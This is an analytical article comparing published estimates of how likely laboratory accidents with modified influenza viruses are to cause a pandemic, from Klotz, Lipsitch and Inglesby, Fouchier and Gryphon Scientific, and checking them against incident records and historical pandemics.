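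The denominator is too large, which makes p too low. Klotz wants the rate for BSL-3 laboratories, but the 4,067 laboratory-years also include institutions that work only at other levels. Klotz and Sylvester admitted the same fault in their 2,044 laboratory-years and said the CDC had not supplied the breakdown they asked for. Some registered institutions may also hold only toxins or plant pathogens, which can't infect people.

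In late 2016, about 70 percent of the registered laboratories were BSL-3. If that share held throughout, the denominator is about 2,850, and seven events again give a p of 0.246 percent. The two corrections happen to cancel out, so 16 percent is a reasonable estimate from these records, though not for the reason Klotz gives.

Klotz also counts each institution as one "laboratory", although it may contain several. A university where many groups handle select agents has more chances of an infection than a single influenza group, so p may be too high for the groups he is worried about.

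### Recent years

Klotz's data end in 2017. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates these laboratories, has published figures up to 2024. In that year it had 230 registered institutions, down from 291 in 2015. It received 273 reports of releases, which include any exposure of a worker. Only 83 of these reports came from registered institutions. The others came from places such as hospital laboratories that had found a select agent in a sample. None of the releases caused illness.

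The Federal Select Agent Program's 2018, 2019 and 2022 reports also record no identified illness. One worker fell ill with Q fever in 2020, according to USDA (2022), the agriculture department that helps run the programme. The programme reported that another caught tularaemia in 2023 from a cut while dissecting an infected animal outdoors. Neither case came from a registered institution. For 2021, the programme's summary rules out illness among the general public but not among workers.

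These six years, excluding 2021, add roughly 1,450 laboratory-years. At Klotz's rate, we would expect three or four infected workers, in two or three separate events. The reports show none at registered institutions, which suggests a lower rate.

However, the reports count illnesses, not infections. Healio's *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015* (2016) says that none of 908 monitored workers became ill that year, yet Klotz counts three infections for 2015. Without the two events behind those infections, his record has five. At that rate, six years without a case would happen by chance about one time in six, so the recent reports don't contradict his estimate. If the reports do mean that nobody was infected, the combined record gives a p of about 0.13 percent and an 8 or 9 percent chance of an escape within five years.

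### The NIH incident reports

Klotz's second dataset gives much higher figures. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires laboratories to report accidents with pathogens that contain recombinant DNA (DNA that researchers have joined from different sources). Klotz used a freedom of information request to obtain 187 incident reports from BSL-3 laboratories for 2004–2017, and he counted 13 undetected infections among them.

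No list showed how many institutions should have been reporting, so Klotz counted each institution's years from its first report. An institution that first reported in 2010, for instance, contributes eight years. The 58 institutions in the data add up to 458 laboratory-years, so p is 2.8 percent per laboratory per year, and the chance of at least one escape from 14 laboratories in five years is 87 percent.

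This method almost certainly makes the rate too high. Many of the 13 infections were the first incident an institution reported, so the denominator leaves out that institution's earlier years with no reported infection. Klotz recognises this and offers a lower estimate, which assumes that all 58 institutions had operated since 2004 without any earlier undetected infections. That gives 812 laboratory-years, a p of 1.6 percent and a five-year chance of 68 percent.

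Even the larger denominator leaves out every institution that never filed a report. Nobody knows how many there were, but counting them could lower p substantially. About 200 BSL-3 laboratories were registered for select agents in a typical year. If the same number had done the work that NIH covers for all 14 years, 13 infections would give a p of less than 0.5 percent, about twice the select agent rate.

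Klotz calls the gap between the two datasets a mystery. He suggests that workers may take less care with less dangerous pathogens, that tuberculosis infects people easily through the air, and that select agent laboratories may be more careful because the FBI helps enforce their rules. These may all contribute, but the missing institutions could explain most of the gap.

The total also makes the infections look more certain than they are. Klotz's supplement describes 11 of them, from seven reports. In the clearest case, a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis grazed a finger with a needle in 2016 while working with mice infected with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The Intercept's *Student Infected With Debilitating Virus in Undisclosed Biolab Accident* reports that the student saw no blood, went home, and mentioned the needle only after falling ill days later.

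Six of the 11, by contrast, felt well and were identified only through tests. Three had positive tuberculosis tests, and at least two of their institutions said the infection might have come from outside the laboratory. The other three had antibodies to Q fever, but their university did not accept this as a sign of laboratory infection. Klotz finds it hard to believe that three people working with the bacterium had all caught it elsewhere, and he is probably right.

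The Q fever cases also show that the select agent reports are incomplete. The bacterium is a select agent and the tests date from 2006, but the official report for 2003–2006 lists no Q fever among its confirmed releases. So the NIH rate is probably too high, and the select agent rate may be too low.

### Whether ordinary pathogens can stand in for pandemic ones

None of the infections Klotz describes involved influenza. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he argues that other pathogens can serve as proxies for it, because human error, such as dropping things or pricking oneself, causes most accidents and depends little on the pathogen or the biosafety level.

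Klotz cites the 749 incidents that select agent laboratories reported for 2009–2015, of which human error caused 594, or 79 percent. This figure is cautious because he treated every failure of protective equipment as a defect in the equipment rather than as human error. He also cites an earlier batch of the NIH reports, in which human error caused 86 of 128 incidents, or 67 percent. Most of these were slips such as needle pricks and spills.

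Klotz claims more than these shares support. A laboratory that halved both its human errors and its equipment failures would be twice as safe, but the share of incidents due to human error would stay the same. The shares also describe incidents, most of which infected nobody. Only three of the 11 NIH infections had human error as a confirmed cause, and the causes of the other eight were unknown.

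An error infects someone only if the laboratory's other protections also fail, and those protections do depend on the biosafety level. Klotz accepts this when he discusses reporting rules. Select agent laboratories need not report a spill if protective equipment kept the workers from being exposed, and he finds this more reasonable than the NIH rule that every spill counts. The chance of infection also depends on the pathogen. The bacteria behind the ten select agent infections are notorious for infecting laboratory workers, because inhaling only a few can cause an infection. An influenza virus might infect fewer people after the same spill, and vaccination or antiviral drugs could reduce the number further.

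The best evidence for Klotz's argument comes from BSL-4 laboratories, where protection is strongest. He lists two direct releases since 1988. In one, a scientist in Novosibirsk caught Marburg virus in 1990, went home feeling unwell without telling the laboratory's medical service, and had ten guests the next day. In the other, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a drain at Pirbright in England in 2007. Because there are only 22 such laboratories worldwide, Klotz considers the rate comparable to that of BSL-3 laboratories.

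The Pirbright leak did not involve an infected worker, but Klotz's list also omits the scientist in Taipei who caught SARS in a BSL-4 laboratory in 2003. With his count of laboratories, two infections in about 30 years come to roughly 0.3 percent per laboratory per year, close to his p. Two cases are too few to settle the question, but they make it hard to believe that better containment eliminates the risk.

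Some specialists doubt that there is enough data to estimate the probability of an escape. Rocco Casagrande, whose company carried out a large risk assessment for the US government, told Undark that estimating the absolute risk is a bad idea. His team has begun watching people at work to measure how often they make mistakes. Klotz thinks there is enough data.

The stand-in argument also applies an American rate to influenza laboratories that are mostly in Asia, where the rules differ and the rate could be higher or lower. What a laboratory does after an accident also affects p, which counts only infections that nobody detects before the worker goes home. Klotz recommends keeping workers on the premises until it is certain that they are not infected. A laboratory that did this could have as many errors and infections as any other but very few escapes.

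## Why estimates of the annual pandemic risk differ so widely

For a single laboratory working on dangerous influenza viruses, published estimates of the annual chance of causing a pandemic range from about 1 in 1,000 to less than 1 in 33 billion. The estimates are based on much the same accident records, but they differ mainly in their assumptions about how well a laboratory's precautions work and what happens after a worker becomes infected.

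### From one infection to a pandemic

R0 is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is below one, every outbreak eventually dies out. If it is above one, an outbreak can grow, but one that starts with a single person may still end by chance because that person or the first few contacts infect nobody.

How often an outbreak dies out depends on how unevenly people spread the disease. Suppose an outbreak starts with one person and each case infects two others on average. If everybody infects exactly two, the outbreak never dies out. If half of all cases infect four people each and the other half infect nobody, it dies out 54 percent of the time. If one case in ten infects 20 people and the rest infect nobody, it dies out 92 percent of the time.

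SARS spread in this uneven way, and influenza spreads more evenly. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) reported that most influenza cases in the community would infect at least one other person, while most people with a SARS-like coronavirus would infect nobody, even if they mingled freely. This may partly explain why only one of the six laboratory workers who caught SARS in 2003 and 2004 is known to have passed it on.

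The most detailed model of an influenza escape is in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). It simulates the Dutch population person by person, with its households, schools and workplaces, and starts with one infected worker at a laboratory in Rotterdam. Without intervention, the chance of a large outbreak rose from about 25 percent at an R0 of 1.1 to over 80 percent at an R0 above 2. Contact tracing, household quarantine and the closure of most schools within 30 kilometres kept the chance below 10 percent when R0 was under 1.5, but these measures became unreliable for a virus as contagious as the 1918 influenza, with an R0 of 1.8 or more.

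At the lower values of R0, containment usually failed because nobody had noticed the escape. Merler and colleagues put the chance of an escape going unnoticed at 5 to 15 percent. The seeding probability is a separate quantity, though one estimate of it covers a similar range. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took a seeding probability of 10 to 20 percent from a simulation and widened it to 5 to 60 percent to cover simpler models. Klotz (2019) used 5 to 40 percent.

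Regular testing of staff could lower the seeding probability. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a virus like the original strain of COVID-19 in a network of 20 laboratory workers and 980 other people. Without testing, one infected worker led to at least 50 infections within 100 days in 42 percent of runs. Weekly testing cut this to 30 percent if the tests were poor and isolation was slow, and to 20 percent under better conditions. Testing five times a week under those better conditions cut it to 12 percent.

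An outbreak of 50 people is not yet a pandemic, so the 42 percent is too high for a seeding probability. The reductions are more useful, although the model leaves out false alarms, which would far outnumber real infections in a laboratory where infections are rare. Cohen and colleagues also caution that they can't say how much testing would reduce the absolute risk, because nobody has established how often workers become infected.

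### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby made a short calculation to show what a full risk assessment might look like. They used the same data as Klotz and Sylvester, four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, which is a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. They multiplied this rate by their estimate of the chance that an infection would seed a pandemic, 5 to 60 percent, and got a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

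The same paper repeats the calculation with records from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), whose own BSL-3 laboratories had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. That is about one infection per 100 years of full-time work, which gives a pandemic risk of 0.05 to 0.6 percent a year for each full-time worker. A laboratory with five such workers would have a risk of 0.25 to 3 percent a year. This is about 25 times the first estimate, a difference that can result from the choice of accident record alone.

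For the death toll, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of seven billion people and kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. The article gives the result as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but these inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion. The low figure seems to be ten times too small, because the article's lowest expected toll, 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, is 0.01 percent of 20 million. Undark gives the range as 20 million to 1.6 billion, which fits the inputs.

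Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons the estimate might be too high, including staff vaccination and containment stricter than BSL-3. They also thought it might be too low, because many of the laboratories in the denominator were not BSL-3 and other countries may have weaker rules than the United States.

### Fouchier's chain of precautions

Fouchier replied in January 2015 that such averages ignored the precautions in his own laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. None of the infections in the US records involved a virus, so he put the starting rate at less than one in 70,000 per person per year. He then reduced it for each precaution in turn:

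- airtight cabinets, trained staff and working in pairs: 1 in 700,000
- vaccination, 65 percent effective: about 1 in 2 million
- antiviral drugs after any exposure, 80 percent effective: about 1 in 10 million

With ten workers, this means less than one infection in a million years. Fouchier also divided the seeding probability of 5 to 60 percent by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because the worker would be in quarantine, and by two because the virus was adapted to ferrets. That left 0.00025 to 0.003 percent. Multiplying the higher figure by the infection rate gives one event in 33 billion years, which he called negligible because the Earth is about five billion years old.

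His result is about 40 million times lower than the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The next table shows where the difference comes from.

| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, per person | 14 | No viral infections in US records |
| Equipment, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 3 | Studies of the general population |
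| Antiviral drugs | 5 | Clinical studies |
| Less virus shed | 100 | Assumption informed by clinical studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | One contact or none, not about 100 |
| Weaker spread between people | 2 | Assumption informed by ferret experiments |

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed nearly every step. On the starting rate, they pointed out that when no infections occur in a given number of laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number, because at that rate a clean record would occur by chance 5 percent of the time. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is 0.15 percent, only slightly below the 0.2 percent they had started from. Viral infections had also occurred in or around high-containment laboratories in other countries, including the SARS cases in Singapore, Taipei and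 Beijing.

The rate per person is also flawed because it counts everyone with permission to enter a laboratory that holds select agents, however rarely they go in. The NIAID rate, which is based on hours worked, is about 700 times higher.

They called the factor of ten for equipment and training arbitrary and said that no data supported the factor of 100 for quarantine. They estimated from clinical studies that vaccination and drugs would reduce an infected worker's infectiousness by a factor of five to eight, not 100.

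The reasoning behind the quarantine factor is also weak. Fouchier assumes that a quarantined worker would meet at most one person, a partner at home, whereas an adult ordinarily meets about 100. But people infect household members far more easily than casual contacts. In Merler and colleagues' model, 30 percent of transmission happens at home. Removing every other contact would therefore reduce spread by a factor of about three, unless the partner also stayed away from the worker or from everyone else.

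According to the reply, Fouchier also counted some protections twice. Many workers in the US records were already vaccinated or received prompt treatment after an exposure, so the 0.2 percent partly reflects those measures. Subtracting their full benefit again makes the estimated risk too low.

Finally, an accident may happen outside the laboratory where the pathogen is meant to be contained. In three incidents in 2014, laboratories of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent anthrax, Ebola and H5N1 influenza samples out of high containment because staff thought the material was harmless or didn't know what it contained. Vaccinating staff at the laboratory that sends a sample doesn't protect people at the one that receives it. Similarly, the Singapore student and the Beijing intern caught SARS although neither was supposed to be working with it.

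The most serious mistake is multiplying the factors as if they were independent, because several of them fail together. If nobody notices an exposure, the worker gets neither drugs nor quarantine. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together can't reduce the risk by more than 90%, however well they work in the other nine cases. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *Accidental work-related (laboratory) release of a hazardous pathogen*, an exposed worker would more likely report the accident, recover and infect nobody. That is probably true of most accidents, but the pandemic risk comes mainly from the exceptions.

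An estimate this low is also very sensitive to the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier had missed something important and that his laboratory's true risk was at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the overall risk would be about 1 in 10 million a year. That is still small, but it is more than 3,000 times his figure.

Fouchier's laboratory is probably still safer than an average BSL-3 laboratory, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that an assessment should account for its extra precautions. Klotz (2015) calculated that if 30 laboratories worked for ten years, a tenfold improvement would reduce the chance of at least one escape from 45 to about 6 percent. At Fouchier's infection rate, the chance would be 0.03 percent.

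In his reply to Klotz, Fouchier (2015) stressed that Dutch and American inspectors had audited his laboratory, and that most of the safety arguments against his research applied equally to natural pathogens. The inspections show that the precautions exist, but not how often they fail. The second point is fair, but it is a reason to worry about natural pandemic strains too, rather than to worry less about modified ones.

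### The Gryphon assessment

Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) was the official attempt to settle the argument. The US government had paused funding for certain gain-of-function research in October 2014, and NIH hired the consulting firm to study its risks and benefits. According to Undark, the firm expected one infection from a US influenza or coronavirus laboratory every 3 to 8.5 years and gave each infection roughly a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a pandemic. These figures imply one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years.

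The infection rate is largely a guess. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes a draft in which the team said it knew of no infections at about 100 laboratories over 20 years. Most of these laboratories studied seasonal influenza at BSL-2. The team then assumed three infections had happened without its knowledge. Klotz thinks there were probably more, since a worker who caught seasonal influenza in the laboratory would assume it came from somewhere else. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.15 percent per laboratory per year, close to Klotz's own.

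The 1 in 250 figure is the product of a 2 percent chance that an infected worker starts a local outbreak and a 20 percent chance that the outbreak becomes a pandemic. Klotz argues that the first step is unnecessary because one infected person can start a pandemic directly, which would make the true figure about 50 times higher. He is wrong to drop the step entirely, because a virus has to get from the worker to other people before it can spread widely. But 2 percent is very low for influenza. Casagrande, who led the Gryphon study, says that an infected member of the public is much more likely to start an outbreak than a laboratory worker, because laboratories monitor their workers' health and isolate those who are ill.

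Gryphon's 2 percent therefore applies to infections in general, most of which the laboratory is supposed to detect. Klotz counts only undetected infections, and workers with those are much more like members of the public. Each seeding probability may be reasonable for the infections it applies to, but combining Klotz's infection rate with Gryphon's 1 in 250 would count the benefit of detection twice.

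Gryphon's model also gives BSL-3 laboratories a much lower risk of infection than Klotz does. It puts the chance of infection in a laboratory working with SARS at 3 percent of that in a BSL-2 laboratory working with seasonal influenza. When Klotz applied this figure to modified bird flu, he got a pandemic risk of 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year, about 2,000 times lower than his own later estimate. He still thought the research too dangerous. He assumed that a pandemic would kill 90 million people, so this risk equals an average of 16 deaths a year for each laboratory, and no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill that many people.

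Gryphon's team put little trust in its own absolute figures because it had so little data on human error. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who advised the government on the assessment, also doubted the figures. He told Undark that the report was so long and complex that it was "essentially unauditable". Casagrande agreed that it was too complex.

The team preferred to compare modified viruses with natural ones. A comparison needs less data because the unknown rate of spills cancels out if workers spill both kinds equally often. But a government can't use it to judge whether the total risk is acceptable. Klotz argues that people should be afraid even if the probability isn't very high. A rough estimate is enough for that argument, as long as it isn't wrong by a factor of thousands.

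The government resumed funding in 2017, with a new review process for the riskiest projects. In May 2025 a presidential order called for stricter rules, and in June NIH suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The suspension was to last until a new White House policy took effect, according to *High Risk Research* (January 2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

### The estimates side by side

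The published figures cover anything from a single worker to a whole country, so the table shows them as annual probabilities, per laboratory where possible.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly chance of a pandemic | Per laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz, 2019 | 14 laboratories working on modified bird flu | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, select agent data | One BSL-3 laboratory working on a dangerous, transmissible influenza virus | – | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
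| Lipsitch and Inglesby, NIAID data | One full-time worker on such a virus | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 170 | – |
| Gryphon Scientific | US influenza and coronavirus laboratories, taken here as 100 | 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 750 | 1 in 210,000 to 1 in 75,000 |
| Klotz, using Gryphon's figures | One laboratory with the precautions used for SARS | – | 1 in 5.6 million |
| Fouchier | His own laboratory, with ten staff | – | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

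None of these rates applies to laboratories in general. The United States had 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in 2008, according to figures that Merler and colleagues cite, but very few of them handle a virus that could cause a pandemic. If each had the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated, American laboratories alone would cause a pandemic every nine months to seven years, which has not happened.

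### A check against history

Actual pandemics provide a rough check on these estimates. In the 42 years from 1975 to 2016, research or vaccine work probably caused one pandemic, the influenza of 1977, which gives a worldwide rate of 2.4 percent a year. With only one event, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 13 percent. Starting the count just two years before that event also raises the rate.

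The estimated annual rate depends heavily on which pandemics count as laboratory escapes. If the 1977 virus came from a vaccine trial, laboratory accidents caused no pandemics in that period, and the true rate could be as high as about 7 percent a year. Extending the period to 2026 and counting both 1977 and COVID-19 gives two in 52 years, or 3.8 percent a year, with an interval of about 0.5 to 14 percent. Leaving out 1977 and weighting COVID-19 by the 21 percent probability that surveyed experts gave to a research accident lowers the rate to 0.4 percent a year.

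Klotz's 0.5 percent a year for 14 laboratories fits most of these versions. Gryphon's 0.05 to 0.13 percent is harder to compare because it covers only the United States, but adding a few countries with similar risks would bring the total within the range too. The historical record is therefore no basis for choosing between the two estimates. It is no test of Fouchier's estimate either, because that covers only one unusually well-equipped laboratory.

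Fouchier also notes that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3 percent a year, and concludes that the next pandemic is far more likely to come from nature. Klotz's figures also make nature the more likely source, but by a factor of about seven, while Fouchier claims a difference of orders of magnitude.

### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Gryphon also compared accidents with deliberate attacks. Casagrande calculated that if somebody secretly infected a member of the public just once every 50 to 200 years, the pandemic risk would equal that from laboratory accidents. This threshold doesn't predict how often such an attack will happen. Accident rates come from counting past mistakes, and people will probably keep dropping things and pricking themselves about as often as before. Forecasting misuse requires predicting what a few people will want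 to do and whether they will be able to do it, and both can change quickly. Even if experts estimated the two risks to be equal, their estimate for misuse would depend much more on judgement, and a long period without an attack would be weaker evidence against it.
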